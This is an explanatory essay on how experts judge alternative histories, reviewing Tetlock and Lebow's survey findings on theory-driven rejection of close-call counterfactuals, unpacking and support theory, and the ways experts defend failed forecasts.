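# How theory and added detail shape experts' judgments of what might have happened

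## What experts judge when they judge an alternative history

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have followed if a past event had been different. Historians and political scientists make such claims constantly, often without noticing. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, asked experts how easily events such as the Cuban missile crisis or the rise of the West could have gone another way. Their answers tended to follow the theories they already held, and splitting the alternatives into specific parts tended to raise the total probability the experts gave them. The second result is relevant to reading any detailed scenario, including the date-by-date accounts of the future of artificial intelligence that some forecasters now write.

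The missile crisis shows what such a judgment involves. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's more hawkish advisers wanted an air strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon agreed to remove the missiles. Someone might claim that if Kennedy had followed the hawks, the two countries would have gone to war. The changed event, Kennedy's order to strike, is the antecedent of this counterfactual, and war is the supposed consequence. A connecting principle, the causal assumption on which the claim depends, links the two. Here the assumption is that the Soviet government would have hit back after American bombs killed its soldiers, and that neither side could then have stopped. The claim is also a close-call counterfactual, because a small change, a single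 decision that advisers were urging on Kennedy, leads to a very different outcome.

An expert who does not believe in this war may think that Kennedy was never going to order the strike, that the Soviets would have accepted it, or that the first shots would have been fired but other forces would soon have brought events back to a settlement much like the real one. The last of these claims is a second-order counterfactual. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, recounts that General Maxwell Taylor made a similar argument during the crisis. Taylor held that American military superiority left Moscow no choice but to give in, and that if Khrushchev had other ideas, more sober Soviet officials would soon assert their authority. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, discusses an argument of the same kind that spans decades. The historians Colin Martin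 and Geoffrey Parker think that the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army and conquered England in 1588, but that Philip II's feeble successor would have lost the country again fairly quickly. An expert can therefore accept a great deal of contingency in the short run and almost none in the long run, and a single question about "how likely" an alternative was will not reveal this.

### Why claims about causes need counterfactuals

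Many historians would rather avoid counterfactuals. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, contrasts E. H. Carr, who thought them a frivolous parlor game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who held that nobody can draw a causal conclusion from history without assuming something about what would have happened had the cause been different. Fogel has the stronger argument, because to say that *x* caused *y* is to say that, other things being equal, *y* would not have happened without *x*. Carr himself relied on a counterfactual when he held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. As Lebow points out, this implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

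Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, makes the point using degrees of freedom, which in a simple study equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. A scholar with one crisis and one suspected cause has 1 − 1 − 1, or minus one, and can infer nothing about causes from that case alone. The scholar can add cases by finding other real crises that resemble this one but lack the suspected cause, or by imagining this same crisis without it. Nobody has to guess how the real cases ended, but they may differ from the original in important ways that nobody has measured. Fearon also shows that large statistical comparisons depend on counterfactuals. Anyone who infers a cause from a correlation has to assume that if the cases had taken different values on the suspected cause, the unmeasured influences would not have shifted systematically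 along with it. Random assignment secures that assumption in an experiment, but historical causes are not randomly assigned.

So the argument depends on connecting principles, whose flaws can be hard to see. Fogel's most famous counterfactual was that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, because there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society with the technology to produce automobiles would almost certainly have developed railroads as well. The principle Fogel used to explain the continued growth therefore undermines his premise that there were no railroads.

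Many scholars draw their connecting principles from covering laws, general causal rules that they use to explain particular historical outcomes. One such rule is that a government facing a much stronger opponent backs down. Under that rule, the Soviet retreat in 1962 looks inevitable. The rule also applies to the alternative history. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, the Soviets would have been just as outgunned and would still have backed down. A scholar who believes the law but concedes that the strike would probably have led to war is also conceding that the law would probably have failed if Kennedy had made a different decision. We should therefore expect experts' theories to predict their answers. It is harder to say whether this is a fault. Someone with good evidence for a general rule ought to use it to judge cases that nobody can observe. But because nobody can rerun October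 1962 to check the theory or the counterfactual, scholars can use the theory to support the counterfactual and then use the counterfactual to defend the theory.

Scholars have proposed standards to keep this under control. The most relevant here is the minimal-rewrite standard, which is to change as little of the record as possible. The idea goes back to Max Weber, and *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 2020; first published in 1996) includes it among its criteria. The more a writer disturbs the goals and circumstances of the people involved, the harder it is to predict what they would do. Replacing Kennedy with Richard Nixon is a larger rewrite than having Kennedy choose differently. Lebow points out that a President Nixon might well have sent American troops into the faltering Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and with Castro gone there would have been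 no missiles in Cuba to bomb. Even a tiny change may be inadequate, because it can be arbitrary or need a long string of further developments to produce a different outcome.

Hindsight bias and need for closure can both push people toward thinking that what happened had to happen. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how predictable it was. They find it hard to recall that they were once unsure. When Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War, almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also insisted that arms control or German unification could easily have failed without their own skill and connections, and they struggled to reconcile the two beliefs when the interviewers pressed them. Need for closure is a preference for definite, simple answers over ambiguity.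 It is a trait that varies from person to person, and psychologists measure it by questionnaire. Hindsight bias could lead a whole profession to see events as inevitable, and differences in need for closure might help explain why some of its members go further than others.

### Longer chains and finer divisions

A scenario is a specific account, dated or at least in order, of how events might unfold or might have unfolded. "Kennedy bombs Cuba and there is a war" becomes a scenario when the writer says which sites the Americans hit, what Khrushchev does about Berlin the next morning and who fires the first nuclear weapon. Readers generally find the longer version more convincing. Whether that is justified depends on what the detail does. It can add steps to a chain, all of which must occur, or divide a class of outcomes into parts, any one of which would be enough.

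The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that, for most real events, probability theory does not determine the right probability. It only constrains how one person's probabilities relate to each other. Nobody can prove that a 20% chance of war in 1962 is too high, but some sets of probabilities cannot all be right, whatever the facts were.

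For a chain, the constraint is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

An American air strike followed by a Soviet counterattack, for example, cannot be more probable than the strike alone, because every course of events that includes both includes the strike. This holds whether or not the strike makes the counterattack likely. The probability of both is the probability of the strike multiplied by the probability of a counterattack *given* the strike. If the first is 30% and the second 50%, the probability of both is 15%. Adding a third step with a 20% chance, given the first two, lowers the total to 3%. An added step that is certain to follow leaves the probability unchanged, but no added step can raise it.

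A counterfactual quickly becomes less probable as it depends on more steps. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant example in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and invents a style that keeps romanticism in check, so Europe avoids nationalism, both world wars and the Holocaust. If each step has an even chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 3% with five steps and 0.39% with eight.

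The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. People make it easily because each added event may supply a reason for the others. The claim that Khrushchev attacks West Berlin sounds odd on its own, but if he attacks in reply to the bombing of his missiles in Cuba, it sounds like something he might do. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging probability by how well an outcome fits their picture of the person or situation (representativeness) and by how easily examples come to mind (availability). A more detailed description can fit that picture better and bring examples to mind more easily, even though it covers fewer possibilities.

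Any one detailed alternative is improbable because there are so many of them, but their probabilities add up, so the arithmetic does not imply that the actual course of history was inevitable, or even probable. Lebow therefore asks writers to specify whether they mean one particular world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than the actual one.

The other kind of detail applies to a set of worlds. It is added by unpacking, which means replacing a general description of the set with a list of its specific parts. If the parts do not overlap and leave nothing out, their probabilities add up to the probability of the whole set. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that a stranger in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The rule of extensionality requires two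 descriptions of the same set of events to get the same probability. Unpacking changes only the wording, so it should not change the total.

The same rule links two measures that Tetlock and Lebow used. An inevitability curve plots an expert's date-by-date estimates of the probability of the actual outcome, such as a peaceful end to the missile crisis. An impossibility curve plots the expert's estimates for all the other outcomes combined. Either the actual outcome or one of the others had to happen, so the two estimates for any date must add up to 100%. An expert who puts peace at 80% on some day in October is therefore putting all other outcomes combined at 20%.

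The probabilities an expert gives to alternative histories can fail to add up. Suppose a historian judges that the Cuban missile crisis had a 20% chance of ending in war. A colleague then asks her about six kinds of war, sorted by what started the fighting: an air strike, an invasion of Cuba, a clash between ships at the blockade line, the shooting-down of a plane, a Soviet move on Berlin, or anything else. She considers each in turn and gives it 6%, which seems modest each time. The six add up to 36%, and with her 80% for peace the total is 116%. Judging a whole class less probable than the sum of the probabilities given to its separate parts is called subadditivity.

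Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main departure from ordinary probability is that people attach their judgments to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same thing may get different numbers. The first formula is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where A and B are two rival descriptions, say "war" and "peace", and P is the probability that a person judges A to have when B is the only alternative. The letter s stands for support, a number for how strong the evidence for a description seems to that person. Only the ratio matters. If war has a support of 20 and peace a support of 80, the judged probability of war is 20/100, or 20%, and that of peace is 80%. With only two descriptions in play the judgments always add up properly.

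The second formula covers unpacking:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

A1 and A2 are non-overlapping parts that together make up A, such as "war that begins in Cuba" and "war that begins elsewhere". The left term is the support for the general description, the middle term is the support for the parts named together in one description, and the right term is the sum of the supports when a person weighs each part separately. Extensionality would require the first two terms to be equal, since "war" and the list of its parts cover the same events. Support theory allows the list to have more support, because naming a part can bring to mind a possibility that the word "war" did not, or make a vague one more vivid. In the original version of the theory, the last two terms were equal, but a later revision allowed the sum to be larger.

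Suppose that listing the ways a war could have started raises its support from 20 to 30, while peace stays at 80. The judged probability of war rises from 20% to 30/110, about 27%. If the list instead covers the ways diplomats might have settled the matter, and raises the support for peace from 80 to 120 while war stays at 20, the judged probability of war falls to 20/140, about 14%. No one has learned a new fact about 1962 in either case. Whether added detail raises or lowers the judged probability of war depends on which outcome is described in more detail.

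The historian's 36% fits the same account. When she considers the clash at sea by itself, she lumps together the other five kinds of war and every kind of peace, and gives them less support than she would if she considered each one. The clash at sea therefore gets a bit more than its share, and so do the air strike and the other kinds of war when she considers each in turn.

She has made a mistake somewhere, but we can't tell where from her numbers alone. She may have overestimated the chance of each small war once she pictured it vividly. She may also have underestimated the chance of any war at the start, because she had not thought about ships or stray planes. In that case the list was helpful, and she should discard her 20% estimate.

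## Which alternative histories experts reject: the surveys of 1998 and 2001

In his earlier surveys, Tetlock wanted to know which experts would reject an alternative history and on what grounds, rather than whether their probabilities add up. He suspected that people resist a close-call counterfactual when it threatens a theory they use to explain the past, and that people who like definite answers resist it more. In the first study of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), 94 specialists in world politics completed his questionnaire, 37% of those he approached. He and Lebow reported three more such studies in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), using samples of 87 and 63 specialists, with response rates of 29% and 31%.

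All four studies are correlational, because researchers cannot randomly assign experts to hold a theory such as the balance of power. The researchers measured what each expert believed in general and how that expert rated particular counterfactuals, then checked whether the two were correlated.

### What the experts had to rate

The belief scales measured how far an expert agreed with general claims that work as covering laws. One claim is that when a state becomes strong enough to dominate its neighbors, they combine against it. Political scientists call this balancing, and many use it to explain why Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler all failed to master Europe. Another is that fear of nuclear war made both superpowers cautious, which would explain why the Cold War never turned into open war. For the rise of the West, the theory was that Europe had deep advantages that would have made it dominant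 sooner or later.

The counterfactuals were close calls that would count against these theories. In one, Germany attacks France in August 1914 but respects Belgian neutrality, so Britain stays out of the war and France falls. In another, bad weather over Cuba delays the American discovery of the Soviet missiles until they are ready to fire, and the Soviets then refuse to remove them. In a third, Stalin survives his 1953 stroke in a reckless frame of mind, and a third world war follows. The items on the rise of the West went back to the Mongol invasion of Europe in the thirteenth century.

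The researchers asked for a separate rating on each of three ways to reject such a story. Someone who doubts that an air strike on Cuba would have led to war could use the same three. In the Belgian example, they are as follows:

An expert can reject an alternative history by denying that its antecedent was changeable. Germany's generals had built their plan for a quick victory around a march through Belgium, so a Germany that spared Belgium would have needed a different plan, and perhaps different generals. Experts rated how easily the antecedent could have come true without changing much else in the historical record, a question that applies the minimal-rewrite standard.

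The expert can also attack the connecting principle, accepting the antecedent but denying that the consequence would follow. For example, the expert could argue that Britain would have found another reason to fight whatever happened to Belgium, because it had strategic reasons to keep Germany from crushing France.

Finally, the expert can resort to a second-order counterfactual, accepting that Britain stays out and France falls but arguing that later events would have led to much the same outcome. On this view, German control of the continent would have frightened Britain, Russia and eventually the United States into a coalition, which would have defeated Germany a few years later than it actually lost.

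The separate ratings matter because two experts might both find the Belgian story implausible for different reasons. One might think the German war plan was rigid, while the other might think Britain would have fought regardless. Only the second would be defending the balance of power.

The questionnaires also measured need for closure. In 1998 Tetlock combined it with preference for simplicity into one score. In questions of this type, people report, for instance, whether they dislike problems with many possible answers, or are still eager to hear a different opinion after making up their minds.

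### How strongly theory predicted rejection

The more firmly experts believed a theory, the more they rejected the close calls that cast doubt on it. Belief in the theory had an average correlation of about 0.54 with denying that the consequence would follow, and about the same with claiming that history would have returned to course. Its average correlation with denying that the antecedent was changeable was only 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 29% for 0.54 and 8% for 0.29.

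That gap makes sense, because a theory about how states respond to threats doesn't predict the weather over Cuba. Someone who believes in nuclear deterrence can agree that the weather might have been worse and still think that the two governments would have found a way out of the crisis. Believers can accept an antecedent and keep their theory as long as they think the consequence would not have followed, or would not have lasted. But a theory does bear on the antecedent when the antecedent is a decision that the theory covers. If fear of nuclear war makes leaders cautious, it made Kennedy cautious too, so a believer in deterrence has a reason to think that he was never likely to bomb Cuba. Belief in a theory should therefore correlate somewhat with the antecedent ratings, but more weakly than with the other ratings.

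Regressions that combined belief in the theory with need for closure accounted for more of the variation in experts' ratings. The share they accounted for (R²) ranged from 34% to 49% in 1998 and from 41% to 47% in 2001. These figures are large for a survey of attitudes, but they leave more than half of the variation unexplained, presumably in part because experts know different things about different crises and in part because people answer questionnaires somewhat inconsistently.

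Need for closure mattered mostly in combination with theory, which statisticians call an interaction. Think of two groups of experts, one fond of definite answers and the other comfortable with ambiguity. In both groups, believers in a theory reject more close calls than doubters do, but the difference between believers and doubters is wider among those who are fond of definite answers. In a regression it looks like this:

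rejection = a + b·T + c·C + d·(T × C)

T is belief in the theory and C is need for closure, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect of one extra unit of T is b + d·C, so it depends on the expert's need for closure. With made-up values of 0.4 for b and 0.2 for d, the effect is 0.6 for an expert whose need for closure is one standard deviation above average and 0.2 for an expert one standard deviation below. Someone with a high need for closure but no commitment to the theory would have no special reason to reject the close call.

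Belief in the theory also predicted rejection of the counterfactuals that undid the Cold War, but the link was not reliably steeper among experts with a high need for closure. This missing interaction is hard to interpret because a real one is easy to miss in samples of under a hundred. The same small samples also make it easier for an interaction to appear by chance in the other topics. The finding about theory is better supported than the finding about closure.

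### One finding or two?

The 1998 and 2001 papers report the same two average correlations, 0.54 and 0.29, which is a reason to doubt that the 2001 studies independently replicated the 1998 one. A correlation of 0.54 from about 90 people has a standard error of roughly 0.07, and a correlation of 0.29 has one of nearly 0.10. Averaging over several items reduces this error only somewhat, because the same people answered all the items. Even if two separate groups of experts reasoned exactly alike, their averages would usually differ by a few hundredths. Agreement to the second decimal place on both figures is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence.

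The sample sizes and response rates differ, so the 2001 samples are not identical to the 1998 sample. They could still share respondents, or one paper could have reused averages from the other. Unless the samples are shown to be separate, it is safer to treat the two papers as one body of evidence about how theory relates to rejection than to count the later paper as independent confirmation.

Another worry is that between 63% and 71% of the people approached did not answer, and nobody can tell from the replies alone how this affected the correlations. A questionnaire about the balance of power probably appeals most to people with strong opinions on it, whether for or against. If the samples had a larger share of such people than the profession does, the correlations would be higher than in the profession as a whole, because a wider spread of beliefs makes any real link easier to see. The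 correlations could also be too low, if only open-minded people had the patience to consider a long list of what-ifs.

The scales measured commitment to theories of world politics, and captured political ideology only indirectly. A conservative and a liberal can both think that states balance against a would-be conqueror. Conservatives may be readier than liberals to credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, so the deterrence scale may partly reflect ideology. But the correlation of 0.54 with belief in deterrence can't be treated as a correlation of the same size with being on the right, and these surveys cannot show that experts' politics decide which alternative histories they find believable.

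### When rejecting a close call is reasonable

Tetlock called the three ways of rejecting a counterfactual "belief-system defenses", and the subtitle of the 1998 paper gives the experts' position as "I was not almost wrong". He concedes that a sound theory ought to constrain what a person thinks possible, so rejecting a counterfactual need not be a sign of bias, although both phrases are easy to read that way.

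A small calculation shows how far this goes. Take the rule that an outgunned government backs down, and two experts who differ only in how much they trust it. Both think that if the rule held in October 1962, an American air strike would have had a 5% chance of leading to war, and that if it did not hold, the chance would have been 50%. One expert is 90% confident in the rule. Her probability of war after a strike is

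0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The other is 30% confident in it, and gets

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50% = 36.5%

Neither person has made a mistake, since each has applied a general belief about governments to a particular one. If Tetlock surveyed a hundred people like these, he would find a strong correlation between believing the theory and rejecting the close call, even if none of them were biased. At least one of the two must trust the rule too much or too little, but that depends on the evidence for the rule, which the survey did not cover.

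Experts' views of a case could also shape their belief in the theory. Until the Germans entered Belgium, the British cabinet was badly divided over whether to fight, and several ministers were prepared to resign. A historian who has spent years studying those cabinet meetings may conclude that Britain really might have stayed out, and may trust balancing theory less as a result. She would then score low on both the belief scale and rejection. Her answers would add to the correlation, even though she had let a case count against a general rule, as a scholar should.

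People who accept close calls have theories too. Someone whose theory is that individual leaders make history will find the story about Stalin's stroke more believable than someone who looks at military balances will. The correlation shows that believers and doubters disagree about particular cases, but not which of them is distorting the record.

Some of the belief items also nearly restate the counterfactuals. Suppose an expert agrees that fear of nuclear war kept the superpowers from fighting each other. A few pages later he reads about a world in which Stalin lives on and the superpowers do fight. If he rejects that scenario, he is doing little more than repeating his earlier answer. The same is true of the claim that states combine against a potential conqueror, since in the Belgian story Britain fails to do so and Germany conquers France. Experts who are merely consistent will produce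 a high correlation between questions that overlap this much, so the figure of 0.54 must partly measure whether they remember what they have just said they believe. A more informative test would measure belief in the theory with items about other places and periods, such as the balance of power in ancient China, and see whether those predicted the answers on 1914.

At least one item also contained a factual error. As printed, it ties the Mongols' halt in Europe to the death of Genghis Khan, who died in 1227. The Mongol armies overran Hungary and beat the Poles in 1241, and historians connect their withdrawal with the death of his son and successor Ögedei late that year. Even this connection is disputed, and some historians think that a shortage of pasture or the number of stone castles would have turned the Mongols back anyway. An expert who knew the dates could reject the item without having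 any view about whether the rise of the West was inevitable, so a low rating was not always a defense of a theory. Another expert might silently correct the name and answer the question the researchers apparently meant to ask. One bad item does not invalidate a study, and errors like this are more likely to weaken a correlation than to create one.

The interaction with need for closure looks like better evidence of bias, since preferring definite answers is no reason to think that Britain would have fought in 1914. If two people hold the same theory and have the same evidence, but the one who dislikes ambiguity rejects more close calls, then something besides the evidence seems to influence their judgments. The second study in the 1998 paper supports this reading, because experts with a high need for closure readily accepted close calls when these excused their own failed forecasts.

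Even so, the interaction may have an innocent explanation, which is that experts who dislike ambiguity are more consistent. Consider an expert who agrees strongly that states always combine against a would-be conqueror, and who also agrees that Britain could easily have stood by while Germany conquered France. Although he sounds open-minded, it isn't clear what he believes. If he means that states *usually* combine, his answers are consistent, but he should perhaps have agreed less strongly with the general claim. People with a high need for closure may also be more confident in their theories than an agreement scale can show. Two experts can both mark the highest point on the scale when one is 80% sure and the other 99% sure, and they should then answer the question about Belgium differently.

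Counting the same evidence twice would be plainly unreasonable. An expert who decides that the superpowers never came near war because deterrence works cannot reasonably cite the lack of near misses as a further reason to believe in deterrence. Some experts surely do this. A correlation between belief and rejection would look the same either way, which is why the experiments matter. In the experiments, the researchers changed how experts imagined alternatives but not the historical evidence, and the links with theory weakened after experts had unpacked the alternatives into parts.

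### Caplan's defense of counterfactual history

The economist Bryan Caplan argues against giving up on counterfactual history in a 2015 post on Econlib. He was answering people who thought that Tetlock's book on forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment*, had exposed all such talk as conceit, but his argument also applies to the surveys' finding that experts' what-ifs closely follow their theories. On Caplan's reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident on questions that experts dispute. Tetlock deliberately left out easy questions because he wanted ones that would pass what he called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts might do very well on the easy ones, and Caplan thinks that a good deal of counterfactual history is easy.

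Caplan's examples remove a rare and powerful event and let ordinary life continue. If Julius Caesar had not been assassinated in 44 BC, he would very likely have led Rome for another five or ten years, and the civil war that followed his death would not have happened. Caplan has no idea whether the empire would then have lasted longer or shorter. If Gavrilo Princip had not shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Europe would probably have stayed at peace for at least a few more years, because incidents shocking enough to set off a major war are very rare. For Lenin, Caplan relies on specific evidence as well as rarity. He says that if Lenin had died early in 1917, the Bolsheviks would not have overthrown the Kerensky government by force. In decades of studying the period, Caplan has not heard of another party that seriously considered a coup like Lenin's.

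Caplan advises choosing events that were potent but rare, extrapolating from long-run trends, and stopping after a decade or two. The time limit is sensible because it leaves little room for second-order counterfactuals. Forces that need fifty years to bring history back on course would not have time to do so. The limit also fits the surveys, where much of the disagreement between believers and doubters was about whether a change would have lasted.

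Caplan's confidence about 1914 is harder to share. Extrapolating from a trend, like any other counterfactual, requires a connecting principle. Here the principle is that the years after 1914 would have resembled some earlier period of peace, and the estimate depends on which period is chosen. If general wars among the great powers happen about once a century, the chance of avoiding one for five years is around 95%. But in the decade before 1914 Europe had two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two wars in the Balkans. Someone who looks at that decade might put the risk at 10% a year, which makes the chance of avoiding a general war for five years 0.9⁵, or 59%. Yet Europe got through every one of those crises without a general war, which a defender of Caplan could cite as evidence that the system was sturdier than it looked. Choosing between these readings requires a view about what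 causes wars.

Several readers who commented on the Econlib post took the opposite view of 1914. One of them, Grant Gould, offered a general test. If the same forces caused an event and its consequences, the event was probably a placeholder, and another would have taken its place. He thinks that nationalism would have led Europe to war without Princip, but that the misery of Tsarist Russia did not lead naturally to communism, so Lenin's death would have mattered. This is a good test, but it only works for someone who already knows which forces produced the war. Whether people call the assassination a placeholder depends on whether they blame nationalism or a few bad decisions in July 1914. So the disagreement between Caplan and his readers looks much like what Tetlock and Lebow found among the specialists.

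Caplan is right about the easy cases, though, which limits what we can conclude from the surveys. The researchers chose counterfactuals on which specialists disagree because they wanted to find out who rejects them. Had they asked whether Caesar would still have been in power a year later if the conspirators had lost their nerve, historians of every school would probably have given much the same answer, leaving little variation for any theory to predict. The 0.54 applies to disputed cases, and the average over all the what-ifs that historians could answer would probably be a good deal lower.

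## How experts treat evidence against their view: failed forecasts and hypothetical archive finds

The surveys asked about alternatives that nobody could check, but a forecast can be checked once its date arrives. For the second study in his 1998 paper, Tetlock went back to specialists whose forecasts had come due and asked how they interpreted the result. He suspected that a close-call counterfactual could be used to defend a failed forecast as easily as to challenge a theory. For example, someone who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power could say that it nearly did.

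### Forecasts for three countries

The specialists made forecasts about five years ahead. In 1988 the experts on the Soviet Union judged whether the Communist Party would still be in control in 1993. At around the same time the experts on South Africa judged whether white minority rule would last, and in 1992 the experts on Canada judged whether Quebec would break away by 1997. By the deadlines, the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, South Africa had ended white rule, and Quebec was still part of Canada.

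Many of the specialists had been quite sure of a different outcome. Tetlock (2002), in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, reports that across these and several similar questions, experts who assigned an outcome a probability of 80% or more were right only 45% of the time.

Tetlock could therefore sort the experts on each country into those whose forecast had failed and those whose forecast had come true. In the follow-up interviews, both groups rated how far they agreed with various statements about what had happened, on a nine-point scale. One of the statements was that another outcome had almost occurred. The average ratings were as follows:

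| Country | Forecast failed | Forecast came true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| South Africa | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 7.6 | 6.8 |

For the Soviet Union, the obvious near miss was the coup of August 1991. Hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency, but gave up within three days. An expert who had expected the Communist Party to survive could argue that the plotters would have won if they had been better organized, or if troops had stormed the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. On South Africa, an expert could point out that F. W. de Klerk, who later freed Mandela, got the chance to lead only because his predecessor had a stroke, and then won his party's leadership by eight votes.

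Canada is the exception. In October 1995 the voters of Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, a margin of about 54,000 votes. After a vote that close, hardly any specialist could say that Canada had never been in danger, though those who had correctly predicted that it would hold together might have liked to. The experts who had been right averaged 6.8, close to the 7.6 of those who had been wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the facts of a case do constrain these judgments when the facts are plain enough. There was no vote count in August 1991, which left far more room to disagree about how close the plotters had come.

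The groups were small, with 11 to 27 people in each. If ratings within a group typically varied by about two points, the difference between a group of 11 and one of 27 has a standard error of about 0.7. On that assumption, the gaps of 2.9 points for the Soviet Union and 2.6 for South Africa are much too large to be due to chance. The gap of 0.8 for Canada could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real difference that the study was too small to detect.

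Experts who had predicted the party's fall also had a reason to deny that the coup nearly worked, because a near miss would make their correct forecast look lucky. They could also use a second-order counterfactual and say that the plotters would have inherited a bankrupt economy and lost power in a year or two anyway. Hindsight bias pushes in the same direction, since everyone now knows that the coup failed. The numbers therefore don't establish that only the experts who were wrong were making excuses, and if the coup did come close, the 4.1 is the figure that needs explaining.

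The gap could also arise without anyone making excuses. An expert who thought in 1988 that the party was strong would naturally predict that it would survive and later think that it had come close to surviving, since both answers follow from the same belief. The question is whether that belief weakened after the party collapsed.

Tetlock also asked the experts how confident they were that they understood the forces at work in the country. Those whose forecasts had failed averaged 6.5, and those whose forecasts had come true averaged 6.8. This compares two groups after the event, so it doesn't show how much any one expert changed. The experts who were wrong could have started out more confident and lost more confidence. But they ended up nearly as sure of their understanding as colleagues who had correctly predicted the most important events in their field, which suggests that the failure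 did not trouble them much.

### Other ways to survive a failed forecast

Tetlock described several defenses in this work besides the claim to have been almost right. One relies on many forecasts being conditional. An expert might predict that the Communist Party will last if the Soviet leadership reforms the economy without loosening its political control. When the party falls, she can say that Gorbachev did loosen political control, so her forecast was never tested. This is a good reply if she stated the condition in advance, but much less convincing if she thought of it only after the party fell.

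Experts also defend failed forecasts by blaming a shock from outside the theory. If an economist predicts growth in a country and an earthquake then strikes it, he learns little about whether his economic theory is right. A specialist on South Africa might make the same defense by citing the end of the Cold War, which removed the white government's argument that it was holding back communism. But it is hard to decide what counts as outside. A theory about how minority governments keep power seems to cover the loss of the main argument they used to win foreign support.

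Some experts say that they were right about the outcome and wrong only about the timing. People who expected Quebec to leave Canada by 1997 could say that it will leave eventually. This defense replaces a dated forecast that failed with an undated one that no amount of waiting can prove wrong.

Experts can also blame the subject, saying that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to judge an analyst by whether a forecast came true. More modestly, they may say that something improbable happened. Someone who gave the party an 80% chance of surviving also gave it a 20% chance of falling, and one such failure proves little. But if experts who say 80% are right only 45% of the time, most of those who were wrong can't have been unlucky. An expert who says politics is unpredictable should also have given a forecast nearer to 50%.

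Finally, some experts admit their error but say it was the right one to make. During the Cold War, an analyst might have thought it safer to overestimate Soviet strength than to underestimate it, because underestimating it could have been fatal. That may well be true, but it is an argument about policy, and a person who believes it should still lower the probability when asked for an honest forecast.

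Each of these replies is sometimes correct, so it is hard to tell when one is just an excuse. But people seem to use them mainly after failures, which suggests that they do serve as excuses. An outside shock can spoil a good forecast or make a bad one come true, yet forecasters rarely volunteer that they were right by luck.

At worst, experts hold views that no outcome can change. The summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* uses the phrase "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" for what he saw among political advisers in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse fitted neither view well, but advisers on both sides rationalized their mistakes.

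### Close calls that help and close calls that hurt

In the surveys, believers with a high need for closure resisted threatening close calls the most. In the forecasting study, experts with a high need for closure were also particularly willing to accept close calls that protected a failed forecast. The second half of the paper's subtitle, "but I was almost right," refers to this defense.

Bias is harder to rule out when people both accept near misses that excuse a forecast and reject near misses that undermine an explanation than when they do only one of these. Suppose people who like definite answers also tend to think that large forces drive history and that small accidents make little lasting difference. They would then reject both the story in which a stroke makes Stalin reckless and leads to a third world war and the story in which a few more determined plotters save the Soviet Union.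 Someone who thinks that small accidents often change history would accept both stories. Neither view of history predicts that a person will accept near misses in one case and reject them in the other.

The two studies asked about different events, and an expert can reasonably think that some events came closer to happening than others. There really was a coup in Moscow, whereas Stalin did not recover and go to war, so a person could accept one scenario and reject the other simply on the evidence. This doesn't explain why experts whose forecasts had failed thought the coup came so much closer to succeeding than did experts who knew the same facts and had been right. Their different beliefs about the party could explain it, however, because, as in the surveys, the experts were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared.

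### Discoveries that nobody made

Tetlock got around this problem in a series of studies first published in the 1999 article on which his 2002 chapter is based. The first two studies were still correlational, comparing experts' political ideology with their beliefs about Soviet history. Tetlock asked experts, for example, what would have happened if the party had deposed Stalin in the late 1920s or early 1930s, if Georgy Malenkov had won the struggle to succeed him in 1953, or if the United States had taken a softer line in the 1980s. In the chapter, Tetlock calls reasoning theory-driven if an observer can predict an expert's answers from abstract preconceptions, and data-driven if the particular facts of each episode constrain the answers.

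The answers followed ideology closely. Conservatives tended to think repression at home and hostility abroad were built into the Soviet system, so replacing Stalin would have changed little. Liberals thought the country had more chances to take a milder course. Conservatives also gave Reagan's military buildup more credit for ending the Cold War, while liberals were more inclined to think the Soviet Union would have changed anyway.

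A general opinion about whether individual leaders matter doesn't fully explain these views. A conservative who thinks Stalin's removal would have made little difference may think Reagan's election made a large one. A liberal who thinks Malenkov could have ended the Cold War thirty years early may doubt that it mattered much who was in the White House in 1983. Each could have good reasons, since the Soviet Union and the United States were different kinds of state and leaders may have had more freedom in one than in the other. But people with opposing ideologies seem to disagree on just those historical questions where the answer would be useful in a political argument.

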